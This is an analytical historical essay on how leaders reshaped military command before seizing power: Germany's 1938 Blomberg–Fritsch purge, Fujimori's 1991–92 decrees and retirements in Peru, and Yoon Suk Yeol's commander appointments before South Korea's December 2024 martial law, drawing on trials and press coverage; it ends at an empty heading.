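Diplomats with good sources could miss the affair entirely. On 27 January, after Blomberg had resigned, an official at the American Consulate General in Berlin (1938) wrote a confidential letter to the State Department in which he reported persistent rumors of a planned putsch in Austria, a request by Mussolini for the removal of the German ambassador in Rome, and the enmity between Göring and Himmler. He did not mention Blomberg or Fritsch. His other information was fairly good, since the ambassador lost his post a week later and Austria lost its independence in March.

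Newspaper correspondents did better, because the marriage gave them something to report. The government had told German papers to print the news of the wedding without headlines or comment. On 31 January the Daily Telegraph's Berlin correspondent described discontent in the army over the marriage and talk of a new chief, in a cable archived in Papers Past as *Unrest in Army*. On 2 February The Times, quoted in Papers Past's *Feverish Activity*, reported that an announcement was coming and that Blomberg would probably go. It attributed his expected departure to the bride's humble origins, which had offended a conservative officer corps. This was partly right, but the correspondent had not learned about the police file and did not suggest that Fritsch was in danger.

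These reports were public two to four days before the announcement and seem to have sped it up. Goebbels read the first suspicious comments in the foreign press on the evening of 31 January and noted that something had to happen before the matter got out of hand. Over the next days he pressed Hitler to decide, because he feared that foreign papers would soon uncover the central facts.

The official explanation on 4 February was that Blomberg and Fritsch had left at their own request for health reasons. Fritsch had suggested reporting sick in a 26 January letter to Hitler. Even Goebbels put "health" in quotation marks in his diary. On the night of 4 February, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Hitler Takes Military Command in Drastic Shake Up of Army Government* listed most of the new appointments correctly and called the changes Hitler's most sensational move since June 1934, when he had Röhm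 and others murdered.

The British press also recognized the scale of the purge at once. A cable in the New Zealand Herald's *Disciplinary Measure* (1938) quotes the Times correspondent in Berlin, who thought it was apparently "the biggest purge of the German armed forces known in modern times". The Times's leading article judged that the Nazi party had substantially increased its control over the army. The correspondent was less accurate about the causes. He believed that the generals had rightly demanded Blomberg's resignation, and that the army then had to compromise by sacrificing Fritsch, whom the public identified with its conservative traditions. He seems not to have known that the Gestapo was accusing Fritsch of a crime.

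A reader who saw through the story about ill health would conclude that Blomberg left because of his marriage, which was a real scandal and reason enough for him to go. The marriage did not explain the removal of Fritsch and Neurath or the end of the war ministry. But because it was true and correspondents had uncovered it themselves, it was probably a more convincing cover than anything the propaganda ministry could have invented.

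Most Germans had little chance to follow the crisis. According to the Daily Telegraph's correspondent, quoted in the same cable, the secret police confiscated twenty foreign newspapers while the German press kept silent. After the announcement, the ministry told editors to insist that Germany had no factions and that there had been no personal quarrels. In France in 1851, deputies had debated Changarnier's dismissal within days, but the Reichstag no longer had the power to ask why the army's commander had gone. On 20 February Hitler told the Reichstag that Blomberg's health had suffered, and he attacked the foreign press for its reporting.

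According to Papers Past's *German Purge*, The Times reported on 9 February that three more generals had resigned and that officers were divided between friends of the dismissed men and supporters of the government. Polish newspapers reported widespread discontent in the army, which Germany denied. The discontent was real but led to no action.

### Fritsch's acquittal and Beck's resignation

Fritsch's best chance of getting his post back was his trial, which opened before a military court on 10 March with Göring presiding. The court adjourned almost immediately because of the crisis over Austria. German troops crossed the border on 12 March, and crowds cheered them. By then the court's investigators had found Captain von Frisch. When the trial resumed, Schmidt withdrew his accusation, and on 18 March the judges acquitted Fritsch on every count.

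A verdict in February might have embarrassed Hitler badly, since many officers already suspected that the SS had framed their commander. But few of them wanted to confront Hitler when the verdict came, six days after he had annexed Austria without a fight. Hitler did not reinstate Fritsch. On 1 April the German press announced that Hitler had congratulated Fritsch on his recovery, which kept up the story about ill health. Fritsch became honorary colonel of his old artillery regiment and died with it outside Warsaw in September 1939.

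Beck remained chief of the general staff, and in July 1938 he proposed that the leading generals resign together if Hitler insisted on attacking Czechoslovakia. None of the dismissed men had attempted anything similar. Beck was convinced that an attack would bring in Britain and France. At a meeting on 4 August, most of the senior commanders shared his fear of a wider war, but Brauchitsch, the army's commander, would not lead them in a joint resignation, so the plan collapsed. Beck resigned alone on 18 August.

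The February purge may not explain this failure, although Brauchitsch owed his post to the purge. Hitler had first favored General Walter von Reichenau, who was closer to the party, but accepted Brauchitsch as Keitel's candidate. The appointment was therefore not a simple case of choosing the most loyal man, the practice that research on coup-proofing examines. Fritsch might not have led a joint resignation either. He had given up his own command in February without calling on other generals to resist, even though he knew the charge against him was false.

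Beck, the officer who had come closest to organizing a refusal, agreed to Hitler's request to keep his resignation secret during the crisis over Czechoslovakia, so no outsider noticed when he left. The public learned of it only at the end of October, more than ten weeks later, after Britain and France had conceded the Czech borderlands at Munich. The Ashburton Guardian and the Timaru Herald's *Army Purge* (1938) then reported that he was the seventeenth high army official to go within a year. Both still attributed the February departures to the trouble over Blomberg's marriage to a typist.

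## Peru, 1991–92: new rules of command before Fujimori's self-coup

On the evening of 5 April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, suspending the constitution and "reorganizing" the courts. He had no legal power to do this. According to Americas Watch's *Civil Society and Democracy Under Fire* (1992), the 1979 constitution let a president dissolve the lower house only after it had voted out three cabinets, and never the Senate. Under another article of the constitution, nobody owed obedience to a usurping government, so an officer who refused to take part would have had constitutional support. The joint command of the armed forces and police nevertheless declared its support for Fujimori at once. He stayed in power until 2000. A later president, Pedro Castillo, attempted a self-coup in 2022 and failed.

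Over the previous twenty months the government had retired or passed over several officers who were in line for high command. Fujimori had also changed the law on how long a commander could serve. Such a change can have the same effect as a purge, because a president who is allowed to keep one general in command indefinitely can wait for the others to reach retirement.

Much of the evidence comes from the trial at which Peru's Supreme Court convicted Fujimori in 2009 of murders by an army death squad. The judges examined the chain of command in detail to establish who had controlled the army. Many of the witnesses were generals who had reason to blame one another and were describing events from more than fifteen years earlier.

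### The first removals

Fujimori was almost unknown when he won the 1990 election. He took office on 28 July without a majority in either house of Congress. During the campaign Vladimiro Montesinos, a former captain, had won Fujimori's trust by resolving a tax-fraud accusation against him. The army had expelled Montesinos in the 1970s, as Lovatón Palacios notes in *Condena judicial contra el ex Presidente Alberto Fujimori*. Fujimori wanted to put him in charge of the National Intelligence Service (*Servicio de Inteligencia Nacional*, or SIN), but the prime minister objected, so Montesinos became an adviser there instead. The Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República concludes in *El Servicio de Inteligencia Nacional*, a chapter of its judgment, that Montesinos ran the SIN in practice while a general held the title, and that he proposed the top commanders of the army and the police and got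 them appointed.

The head of the army's intelligence service, Colonel Córdova, lost his post on the day Fujimori took office. The journalist Gustavo Gorriti, who had been investigating Montesinos since 1983, told investigators that the colonel had circulated Montesinos's record. A note from the service dated 13 July sets out that record, and the first vice-president, Máximo San Román, testified that he had handed it to Fujimori. On 13 August the magazine *Caretas* reported the colonel's retirement and described him as a critic of Montesinos. It called Montesinos "a new Rasputin" with a key role in a purge of the police.

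If Córdova's removal counts as the first visible to the public, it came about twenty months before the self-coup. But in August 1990 it looked like the settling of a personal score, and it came amid many other changes. The journalist Humberto Jara, citing an army major, told the court that Fujimori had begun by replacing all the military leadership except the army commander. Mauceri (1997), in *Return of the caudillo*, describes "a veritable purge" of the previous government's political appointees throughout the bureaucracy. New governments often do this, and in Peru it came before a reform of the state that greatly raised tax revenue.

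The retirement of General Juan Fernández Dávila later that year was more clearly linked to control of the army. Rospigliosi wrote in *El Cuento del Golpe* (*Caretas*, 1996) that Fernández Dávila was due to command the army in 1991, and that in November 1990 Montesinos invented an accusation against him and leaked it to the press. The command went to Pedro Villanueva, whom Rospigliosi calls a weak general. Rospigliosi was a fierce opponent of the government and gives no source for the claim that Montesinos invented the charge. If he is right, the method resembled the false accusation against Fritsch in 1938, except that in Peru the charge reached the newspapers.

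Some testimony supports the description of Villanueva. In January 1991 the SIN prompted army intelligence to lend officers to a police unit. The director of army intelligence said Villanueva had approved this verbally, but Villanueva said he had known nothing about it. He may have wanted to distance himself from a service that later ran a death squad, or his subordinates may have been dealing with Montesinos without him.

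Montesinos filled the intelligence posts in the same months. In January 1991 General Salazar Monroe replaced General Díaz Zevallos as nominal head of the SIN. Colonel Silva Mendoza, who took over the army's intelligence service, testified that Montesinos had offered him the job at the end of November. General Rodolfo Robles, who later broke with the government, said at the trial that intelligence officers became loyal to Montesinos instead of the army's commander.

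### The decrees of November 1991

In June 1991 Congress authorized Fujimori to legislate by decree on pacification, employment and private investment. The government issued more than 120 decrees almost simultaneously just before this authority ran out in mid-November. Thirty-five dealt with pacification, meaning the war against Shining Path (*Sendero Luminoso*), a Maoist insurgency that had begun in 1980. A legal adviser at the SIN testified that he helped draft the decrees on intelligence and pacification, following guidelines from Montesinos.

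*Las Fuerzas Armadas y el gobierno de Alberto Fujimori Fujimori*, by the Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República, explains how Decree 743 changed the rules of command. Until then, the commanders of the army, navy and air force had taken turns as president of the Joint Command, each for one year, extended only in wartime. The decree made the presidency a position of trust, so Fujimori could choose any of the three commanders and keep him there indefinitely. He could also appoint the three commanders themselves for as long as he saw fit.

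Officers normally had to retire when they reached a certain age or had served 35 years, but Decree 752 exempted the commanders of the three services for as long as they held their posts. Without the exemption, Fujimori could have reappointed a general every year only until the general reached one of those limits. The decree also let Salazar Monroe, among others, stay on past retirement. He should have retired in 1992 but remained head of the SIN until August 1998.

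Decree 746 put the SIN in charge of the intelligence system and gave it the rank of a ministry, a secret budget and direct access to the president. The armed forces' intelligence services, which had reported to their own commanders, now came under the SIN. Its head would propose the chiefs of the other intelligence bodies, and officials who withheld information from it could face prosecution. A commander who wanted to know whether his officers or the president were plotting would therefore have depended on an organization that answered to Fujimori and Montesinos.

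The judgment dates all three decrees to 12 November 1991. General Velarde, the air force officer who led the Joint Command that year, dated decree 743 to 8 November. One passage of the judgment dates it to 19 December, probably through confusion with an appointment made that day. The coup came 145 days after 12 November.

Decree 743 also changed how many people had to agree to an order. Velarde testified that the old Joint Command was a committee whose president issued instructions on behalf of the other two members and had no command of his own, and Villanueva said the same. Another general told the court that the three had decided by consensus, and that after the reform the new president of the Joint Command made every decision himself. The commanders of the navy and air force could no longer block a joint operation, so nobody had to dismiss them. They kept their posts, and the reform attracted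 less attention than two dismissals would have.

### General Hermoza and the men he displaced

The officer who benefited most was General Nicolás Hermoza Ríos. He had become the army's chief of staff in 1991, although by seniority the post should have gone to someone else. On 19 December Fujimori made him commander of the army in place of Villanueva, whose term had not ended. On 1 January 1992 Hermoza also became president of the Joint Command, which also made him head of a new operational command for the war inside Peru. The Supreme Court describes him as the country's highest military chief in practice.

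According to Rospigliosi, Hermoza began by retiring Generals Jaime Salinas Sedó, Luis Palomino and José Pastor Vives. All three were "institutionalists", officers loyal to the army and its rules, and they would have led the army if the normal order of promotion had continued. The removals most relevant to command and intelligence were therefore these:

| When | Officer | Post held or expected | Who took it |
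|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | Córdova | Head of army intelligence service | Silva Mendoza, by 1991 |
| Late 1990 | Fernández Dávila | Next commander of the army | Villanueva |
| January 1991 | Díaz Zevallos | Head of the SIN | Salazar Monroe |
| December 1991 | Villanueva | Commander of the army | Hermoza |
| Soon after | Salinas Sedó, Palomino, Pastor Vives | In line to command the army | Hermoza stayed on |

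Hermoza led the Joint Command until August 1998. Under the old rule, its presidency would have changed hands six times in that period, and army generals would have held it only about one year in three. Only four officers held it during Fujimori's ten years in office. Because Hermoza was exempt from retirement, generals just below him could retire without competing for his post. A general who still hoped for it had to please Fujimori, who could keep Hermoza there or replace him.

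Some other promotions went to officers with secrets to hide. In January 1992 General José Valdivia became chief of the general staff of the Joint Command, the second most important military post. Americas Watch had linked him to the army's massacre of at least 28 peasants at Cayara in 1988 and reports that both he and Montesinos took part in the cover-up. An officer in that position had much to fear from an independent congress and judiciary, so Valdivia's past may have made him a safer choice for Fujimori than ordinary loyalty would have.

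Fujimori later found a simpler way to make officers removable. *Acusación Constitucional Nº190*, a congressional accusation against him, records testimony from the navy's commander, Antonio Ibárcena, that newly promoted admirals had to sign undated retirement requests on Fujimori's orders. Filling in the date would have made a dismissal look like a voluntary departure. The practice probably dates from the later years of his rule, so it is weak evidence about how he prepared for the 1992 self-coup.

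### Continuity in the war against Shining Path

At his trial, Fujimori said he had changed the law to win the war. He said Hermoza was efficient and the war needed continuity, which a commander chosen by seniority for a single year could not provide. He thus accepted that he had rewritten the rules to keep a commander in place.

The war was real and very bloody. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Impact of the April 1992 Coup* (1994) reports that a commission under Senator Enrique Bernales counted 22,443 killings between 1980 and 1991. Mauceri's *State Reform, Coalitions, And The Neoliberal Autogolpe In Peru* independently supports the claim that rotation did harm. Mauceri writes that the army moved the commanders of its five regions and of the emergency zones every year so that none could become a local strongman. This form of coup-proofing weakened the army in the field, because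 officers had no time to gain experience and the strategy in many regions changed each year with the commander.

But Mauceri describes damage in the regions and emergency zones, while the decrees gave longer tenure to men at the top. The region that included Lima had one commander in 1991 and another in 1992. The army's intelligence service also changed chiefs again, when Silva Mendoza moved to a different post. If Fujimori's main aim had been continuity in the field, he could have started with these posts.

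Continuity is also a poor reason for removing Villanueva before he had completed a year. Hermoza's tenure lasted far longer than the emergency. Police captured Abimael Guzmán, the founder and leader of Shining Path, in 1992, and political violence fell sharply over the following years, but Fujimori kept Hermoza for almost six years after the capture. Peru probably did need longer and more unified command, and one general testified that the new structure made the conduct of the war more dynamic. But that need does not explain why the government retired the generals next in line and chose a man whom seniority would have passed over.

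### What the public could see before April

The decrees were public laws, and Congress had thirty days to accept, modify or reject them. Critics at the time argued that some could restrict basic rights outside any emergency and that they threatened freedom of expression and privacy. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, which cites a December 1991 bulletin of the Andean Commission of Jurists for these objections, also mentions wider powers for the military and arms for peasant patrols. These worries were reasonable, but they concerned what soldiers might do to citizens, and the Board does not list the tenure of commanders among the objections.

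Fujimori expected a fight with Congress, and on 29 November he urged it to be responsible, adding, "We can't wait 10, 20 or 40 years to change the country." By early December Congress had passed a law repealing six decrees, including number 746, which gave Montesinos's intelligence service its new legal powers. The list of repealed decrees in Poder Judicial del Perú's *Cuestiones de Hecho*, the findings of fact from the trial, does not include 743 or 752, the two that allowed Fujimori to keep a commander indefinitely. Hermoza took command of the army two weeks after the vote.

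Even Congress's repeal of the intelligence decree achieved little. It took effect only in February 1992, and the government restored the decree, with some changes, in July, after the coup. The repeal also could not undo the appointments Montesinos had already arranged. Robles told the judges that Montesinos had been putting the decree's contents into practice since 1990 through his choice of officers. The Supreme Court agrees that he already dominated the military and intelligence by the end of that year.

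An attentive reader in January 1992 could therefore have known that Montesinos influenced appointments, that the president now controlled the tenure of commanders, and that the army had a new chief who had not risen by seniority. All this would also have fit a president who wanted obedient generals for a hard war. The same reader could have followed Fujimori's attacks on Congress and the courts, which were popular because, as Mauceri observes, most people saw some truth in them. *Caretas* had identified Montesinos's role very early, but its August 1990 reporting was about a sinister adviser and did not forecast that the president would close Congress.

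There was also public evidence about the emergency itself. On 23 March 1992, two weeks before the coup, Rospigliosi wrote in his column that Shining Path could not possibly take power. Others were much more worried. Estimates that month gave the movement 5,000 to 20,000 members and control of 25 to 40 percent of the country. Because experts disagreed so widely, Fujimori had little difficulty presenting extraordinary measures as necessary.

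### When the plotters decided

Hermoza admitted in court that he, Fujimori and Montesinos began preparing the coup in February or March 1992. If so, they decided on it within about three months after the decrees and the retirement of Hermoza's rivals, much as Louis-Napoleon may have dismissed Changarnier before deciding on a coup. Rospigliosi believes the conspiracy was older and that Hermoza had already joined it when he took command in December 1991. He argues that Montesinos had worked toward absolute power from the beginning.

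Hermoza had an interest in giving a late date, because an earlier one would have made his appointment part of the plot. Rospigliosi knew the outcome when he wrote, and may have read a single plan into two years of opportunism. The evidence does not settle whether the removals were planned as preparation for the coup. They would have helped the plotters either way. Montesinos quite possibly wanted a dependent army for its own sake and then discovered what it would let the government do.

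The motive for the coup is disputed as well. Fujimori said that Congress was blocking economic reform and the fight against terrorism. Mauceri points out that Congress had passed almost all of his legislative program, though opposition was growing by late 1991. According to Rospigliosi, the plotters had planned to act in June but acted earlier because Fujimori's wife, Susana Higuchi, had made public accusations and Congress might investigate them.

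### 5 April as General Robles told it

Robles commanded the army's Third Region, based in Arequipa in southern Peru. According to Rospigliosi's summary of the account Robles gave *Caretas* in 1996, Montesinos and Hermoza met the heads of the five military regions at army headquarters in Lima at nine in the morning on 5 April. Montesinos did most of the talking, using videos, photographs and diagrams. He told them that Shining Path was about to take power, and that the army therefore had to close Congress, take control of the courts and remove everything that supposedly kept the armed forces from winning.

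Robles had since accused the army of running the death squad, and the SIN had directed a campaign of persecution against him, so he had reason to portray the generals as deceived. But the judges found independently that Hermoza had summoned the regional commanders and the army's high command just before the coup, told them of his decision and assigned them their tasks.

By then the commanders of the other services and the head of the police already knew of the plan. Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República's *Otros efectos de la sentencia* describes a meeting, which it dates to 3 April, where Hermoza told them about it at the army commander's official residence. On his orders, the commander of the special forces division also lent the SIN two hundred soldiers for the coup. This division was the strategic reserve, and the president of the Joint Command could give it orders directly. Before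 decree 743, Hermoza would presumably have needed the agreement of his colleagues in the navy and air force to use it like this.

The regional commanders, by contrast, had about thirteen hours between the briefing and Fujimori's broadcast at 10:30 that night. They were in Lima, far from most of their troops. Secrecy can partly replace a purge, because someone who might refuse has little chance to find allies if they learn of the plan only on the day it happens. Maupas used the same technique in 1851, when he received the police commissioners of Paris one at a time.

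Montesinos's briefing greatly exaggerated the danger. Rospigliosi cites figures from Guzmán's computer, which the security expert Carlos Tapia was about to publish. In Lima, Shining Path had 300 members in its organized forces and fewer than 2,000 including its militias, against at least 100,000 soldiers and police. Nationwide, excluding the Huallaga valley, it had about 150 rifles, 100 submachine guns and 235 handguns. The SIN may not have had these exact numbers in April 1992, but Montesinos had good evidence that his conclusion was false, because in January 1991 police had seized manuscripts in which Guzmán counted his fighters and weapons.

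The exaggeration was believable because Shining Path could still kill and terrify people. In the first months of 1992 almost 40 percent of its attacks were in Lima, and in February it murdered María Elena Moyano, a popular organizer and deputy mayor of one of the city's largest poor districts. Closing Congress did not stop the attacks. In April and May alone, Shining Path set off nine car or truck bombs at police stations and barracks in Lima and neighboring Callao.

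Many officers also needed little persuading. They had complained for years about congressional inquiries, lenient judges and newspapers that reported abuses. The armed forces had their own interest in the decrees that Congress was resisting. They were also poorly paid, and by 1990 a Peruvian general earned a quarter as much as a Chilean one. Polls after the coup showed overwhelming public support for Fujimori, so soldiers did not face the kind of mass protest that makes troops waver. The army might have obeyed even under a different commander. But a commander outside the plot could have warned Congress or insisted on consulting his colleagues, and Fujimori had prevented this by making sure Hermoza held the post.

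That night soldiers and police arrested opposition politicians, trade unionists and journalists, among them Gorriti. The police arrested or held several of their own former chiefs. On 24 April the government dismissed a judge for ordering the release of three police generals. It had already dismissed thirteen Supreme Court judges and the whole constitutional court. Fujimori purged the judiciary after the coup, when he no longer needed to observe the law. The prime minister, Alfonso de los Heros, resigned in protest on 6 April, too late to obstruct anything. In the Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República's *Decisión*, the judges who convicted Fujimori also ordered charges of rebellion against Hermoza.

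### The conspiracy of November 1992

On 13 November 1992, shortly before elections for an assembly that would write a new constitution, the government uncovered a plot by retired and serving officers to remove Fujimori and restore the 1979 constitution. Their leader was Salinas Sedó, one of the three generals Hermoza had retired less than a year earlier.

This is the best evidence that the retirements had removed at least one officer who might well have refused to support the self-coup in April. Salinas Sedó was willing to risk prison to reverse it, and refusing in April would have been easier and protected by the constitution. By November he had no command and needed serving officers to supply the troops that he might once have ordered out himself.

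The inference is limited because retirement may have created some of the opposition it was supposed to remove. A general who expected to lead the army and instead lost his career had a personal grievance as well as a constitutional one. Mauceri attributes the unrest partly to the high command's closeness to Fujimori and partly to reforms that threatened the military's privileges. There is no comparable evidence about Fernández Dávila, whose views on closing Congress were never tested.

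The involvement of serving officers shows that the purge had been incomplete. To control the officers who remained, Fujimori's government watched their loyalty closely and improved living standards for the high command. It also adopted counterinsurgency measures that the military had wanted for years. These measures and Guzmán's capture quieted much of the discontent.

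## South Korea, 2023–24: the reshuffle of commanders before Yoon's martial law

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, South Korea's first in about forty years. Hundreds of soldiers surrounded the National Assembly, where the opposition Democratic Party had a majority, and troops also entered the offices of the National Election Commission. Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Thousands of people came to protest, and lawmakers got into the building and voted the decree down within hours (Newsday, 2025). The Assembly impeached Yoon later that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

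Most of the commanders who sent those troops had held their posts for about fourteen months, and the defense minister above them for about three. Yoon had chosen all of them. Prosecutors and judges have since examined notes, phone records and testimony to establish whether he chose them to carry out martial law, and they still disagree. They date the start of the planning anywhere from before October 2023 to two days before the declaration.

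### The special counsel's finding of December 2025

Lee Jae Myung, who led the Democratic Party in 2024, won the election to succeed Yoon and appointed an independent counsel, Cho Eun-suk, to investigate. On 15 December 2025 Cho announced that Yoon had been planning martial law before the military appointments of October 2023. In that round Yoon made Park An-su army chief of staff and gave the Defense Counterintelligence Command to Yeo In-hyung, the Army Special Warfare Command to Kwak Jong-geun, and the Capital Defense Command in Seoul to Lee Jin-woo. Cho regarded these four as the core team for carrying out martial law, according to Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor on Insurrection Concludes 180-Day Probe* (2025).

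Some of Cho's evidence goes back to 2022, Yoon's first year in office. A former senior intelligence official testified to having heard in July or August of that year that Yoon was planning martial law for after the next parliamentary election. In November 2022 Yoon told leaders of his party over dinner that he had emergency powers and would "sweep everything away", even if he faced execution. A secondhand report and an angry remark are weak evidence of a plan, and Cho placed the concrete discussions later, in the months before October 2023. He concluded that Yoon and his close ally Kim Yong-hyun settled on martial law after the April 2024 election and would have done so whatever its result.

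According to Newsday, Cho also found that the plotters removed a defense minister who opposed them. In August 2024 Yoon made the minister, Shin Won-sik, national security adviser and nominated Kim Yong-hyun to replace him. Kim was a retired three-star general who had run Yoon's presidential security service.

Shin is the only person in this account who lost a post for objecting. Cho's case about October 2023 concerns the men who were appointed, and he does not accuse Yoon of removing their predecessors for fear that they would refuse. The timing did not look odd either, since the armed forces were due for another leadership reshuffle in October 2024. The lead time was less than four months if it starts with the first visible removal of an objector, and about fourteen months if it starts with the October 2023 appointments.

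### Noh Sang-won's notebook

The main evidence that Yoon made the appointments for martial law comes from Noh Sang-won, a retired major general who held no post but had once led the Defense Intelligence Command. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commander referred to prosecution over insurrection charges* (2024) describes the accusation that he went over the plans with serving and former intelligence officers at a burger restaurant in Ansan, southwest of Seoul, two days before the declaration and again on the day itself. Police suspected Noh of planning a private group of about 60 people to take control of the election commission.

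When police arrested Noh in December 2024, they found a palm-sized notebook of 60 to 70 pages at a fortune-telling shop in Ansan. Asia Business Daily's *Former General Noh 'North Wind Operation' Conspiracy?* lists contents including a blockade of parliament, provoking North Korea into an attack, and the phrase "shoot to kill". Noh had also made notes on which generals should get which commands. Cho's team compared these notes with the reshuffle of October 2023 and found that Yoon had made the same appointments. The team inferred that someone had coordinated the appointments with Noh in advance, as part of the preparation for martial law.

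The inference depends on when Noh wrote the list. If he wrote it before the reshuffle, he either influenced the appointments or knew of them early. If he wrote it afterward, he could have copied the names from a newspaper, and even a perfect match would be evidence of neither. Noh admitted to investigators in 2025 that the notebook was his, according to Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor on Insurrection*, but the admission did not establish when he wrote the list.

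Even an early date would not prove the argument, because a retired general with friends in the army might hear about promotions before the public does without having any say in them. Noh could also have filled a notebook of that size over many months, so he may have listed the generals at one time and planned the arrests at another.

### The trial court's ruling of February 2026

On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. It gave Kim Yong-hyun 30 years and Noh 18. But the judges did not accept that Yoon had been preparing for about a year. Asia Business Daily's *'Insurrection Ringleader' Yoon Gets Life in First Trial* quotes them as saying that the measures taken under martial law were "too crude" to have been prepared long in advance with firm intent, and that the prosecution lacked specific evidence. The court found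 that the plotters had made their plan only two days beforehand, and that nobody could determine when Noh wrote in his notebook.

The judges could convict Yoon without deciding whether he had plotted for a year. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), they refused to treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection in itself, because that might deter a president from acting in a real emergency. The decisive act was sending soldiers to the Assembly to stop it from functioning. Yoon's intention that night was enough for the crime, however recently he had formed it. The court therefore did not need to resolve doubts about the notebook in the prosecution's favor, and its refusal to do so does not show that it sympathized with Yoon.

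The court's argument from the notebook was stronger than its argument from the crudeness of the measures. A president can think about martial law for a year and still prepare it badly, particularly if he can tell very few people and can't rehearse. Much of what Cho describes before the autumn of 2024 is talk at dinners and on trips, which does not produce a good operational plan. But the crudeness does count against the idea that Yoon assembled a team for this purpose in October 2023, because a team with fourteen months to prepare should have done better.

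Cho's team appealed within a week. Financial News' *Special Prosecutor on Insurrection* (2026) reports the team's argument that the court ignored logic and common experience when it found that the notebook couldn't be dated. The team also cited Yoon's remark to Lee Jin-woo that he had wanted to move the troops before declaring martial law but everyone had opposed it. It further argued that Yoon, Kim Yong-hyun, Kwak and Yeo had met on 9 November 2024 and worked out how to carry out the plan. If the appeal court accepts this, the finding of two days will be overturned. But the meeting took place less than four weeks before the declaration, so it can't show what Yoon had in mind when he appointed the commanders a year earlier.

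### What investigators found in 2026

A second special counsel, Kwon Chang-young, started work in February 2026 on matters that earlier investigations had not resolved. In May his team reported signs that Yeo's counterintelligence command had been preparing for martial law since the first half of 2024, according to Financial News' *Special Prosecutor Team Says DCC Has Been Preparing for Martial Law* (2026).

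The team then moved its date back to November 2023, based on an account from Admiral Kim Myung-soo, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon made preparations for martial law since late 2023* reports that Kim is said to have told investigators that Yoon asked him on 29 November 2023 whether he would do anything he was ordered to do. By his account, he answered that he would follow orders if they were just, and Yoon flew into a rage. Kwon's team did not rule out that Yoon was sounding out senior officers about martial law.

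If the admiral's account is accurate, Yoon was looking for officers who might refuse, and found one. Yet Yoon did not remove him. The admiral was still chairman in the autumn of 2024, and on 3 December Yoon bypassed him by naming Park An-su martial law commander. The admiral also has a reason to describe himself as principled. The Korea Times' *Special counsel wraps up 180-day probe after indicting Yoon, 57 others* (2026) reports that Kwon's team indicted him in August 2026 for playing a key role in the insurrection. The conversation supports the view that Yoon was testing obedience early, but because it took place after the October appointments, it can't establish why he had chosen Park, Yeo, Kwak and Lee.

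General Kang Ho-pil's case is similarly puzzling. Cho's team found that in July 2024, in Hawaii after a NATO summit, Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun told Kang that Han Dong-hoon was a communist and asked whether the military shouldn't get involved. Han belonged to Yoon's own party but had fallen out with him. Kang was then deputy chairman of the Joint Chiefs and later led the Ground Operations Command. Kwon's team indicted Kang in August 2026, but Yeo testified on 7 September that Kang had opposed martial law so strongly that he was ready to leave the military over it.

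Yeo gave this testimony, covered in Financial News' *Yeo In-hyung* (2026), to explain a note he had typed on his phone on 5 November 2024. In the note he used single Korean letters for people, recorded a "common opinion" among four of them, and added that a fifth could not be trusted. Cho's team thought the four were commanders who had agreed on martial law and the fifth was Park An-su. They read one of the letters as Noh, but Kwon's team thought that letter meant Kang. Yeo agreed that it meant Kang, but said the four shared the opinion that martial law was a bad idea.

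Cho's reading of the note counts against Cho's own theory. If Yoon made Park head of the army in October 2023 as part of a team for martial law, it is strange that Yeo did not trust him with the plan a month before the declaration. The court that tried the commanders in September 2026 also found too little evidence that Park took part in any planning before the declaration. At least one of the four appointments therefore probably had some other purpose.

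In late November 2024, Yeo's command changed the postings of about half its colonels and lieutenant colonels. Yeo also cited this in his defense, saying it would make no sense for an organization about to arrest politicians. His argument is fair against a plan with a fixed date, but less persuasive if only Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun knew the date.

The judges did not believe Yeo. The Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년"*, reports that they found he had met Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun several times before the declaration to discuss how to carry it out, and that he had prepared over a long period. In his notes, Yeo had planned to arrest 14 prominent people, listed places to hold them, and planned to seize the election commission's servers. Events that night largely followed the notes. This panel belonged to the same district court that had dated the planning to two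 days before the declaration.

The special counsel also accuses Yeo of having his command prepare a document, between March and September 2024, that screened generals for promotion with martial law in mind. According to Financial News (2026), Yeo replied that Shin Won-sik, the defense minister at the time, had ordered the document. If that is true, the minister Yoon supposedly removed for opposing martial law had ordered a document that prosecutors now treat as preparation for it.

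### The drones over Pyongyang

A separate trial has produced the best evidence on timing, because the judges excluded the evidence from Noh's notebook and relied on other facts (Financial News, *Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years in First Trial Over 'Pyongyang Drone' Allegations*, 2026). Around October 2024 the South Korean military flew drones over Pyongyang. On 12 June 2026 a Seoul court found that Yoon, Kim Yong-hyun and Yeo had sent them to provoke North Korea and so create grounds for martial law, and it sentenced Yoon to 30 years. The defense said the flights responded to the trash balloons North Korea had been sending across the border. But the flights continued when there were no balloons, and that threat had clearly weakened by then.

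The judges also found that Joint Chiefs chairman Admiral Kim Myung-soo and others had repeatedly opposed the drone flights, but that Defense Minister Kim Yong-hyun kept ordering them. The minister could launch the drones without the chairman's agreement, so the chairman's objections did not stop him.

On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced Yoon's sentence in this case to 23 years. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) attributes the reduction to a narrower reading of the crime of benefiting the enemy, under which the crime requires actual damage to the country's military interests. The judges upheld the central finding that Yoon approved the flights to create conditions for martial law.

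Two courts have therefore dated the preparations to at least two months before the declaration. This could still fit the finding of two days if Yoon spent the autumn trying to manufacture an emergency and had nobody plan the operation itself until December, but it is hard to argue that the idea was new.

The drone judgment also dates Yoon's need to create an emergency from September 2024, when Kim Yong-hyun was taking over the defense ministry. So Shin's replacement looks more like preparation for a self-coup than the October 2023 appointments do. But Yoon kept Shin close, as national security adviser, and Kwon's team has since indicted Shin over Yoon's alleged instructions to officials to justify the failed attempt to the United States and other partner countries. Shin may have opposed martial law and still helped Yoon defend it afterward, or Cho may have overstated Shin's opposition.

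### Where the main case stands

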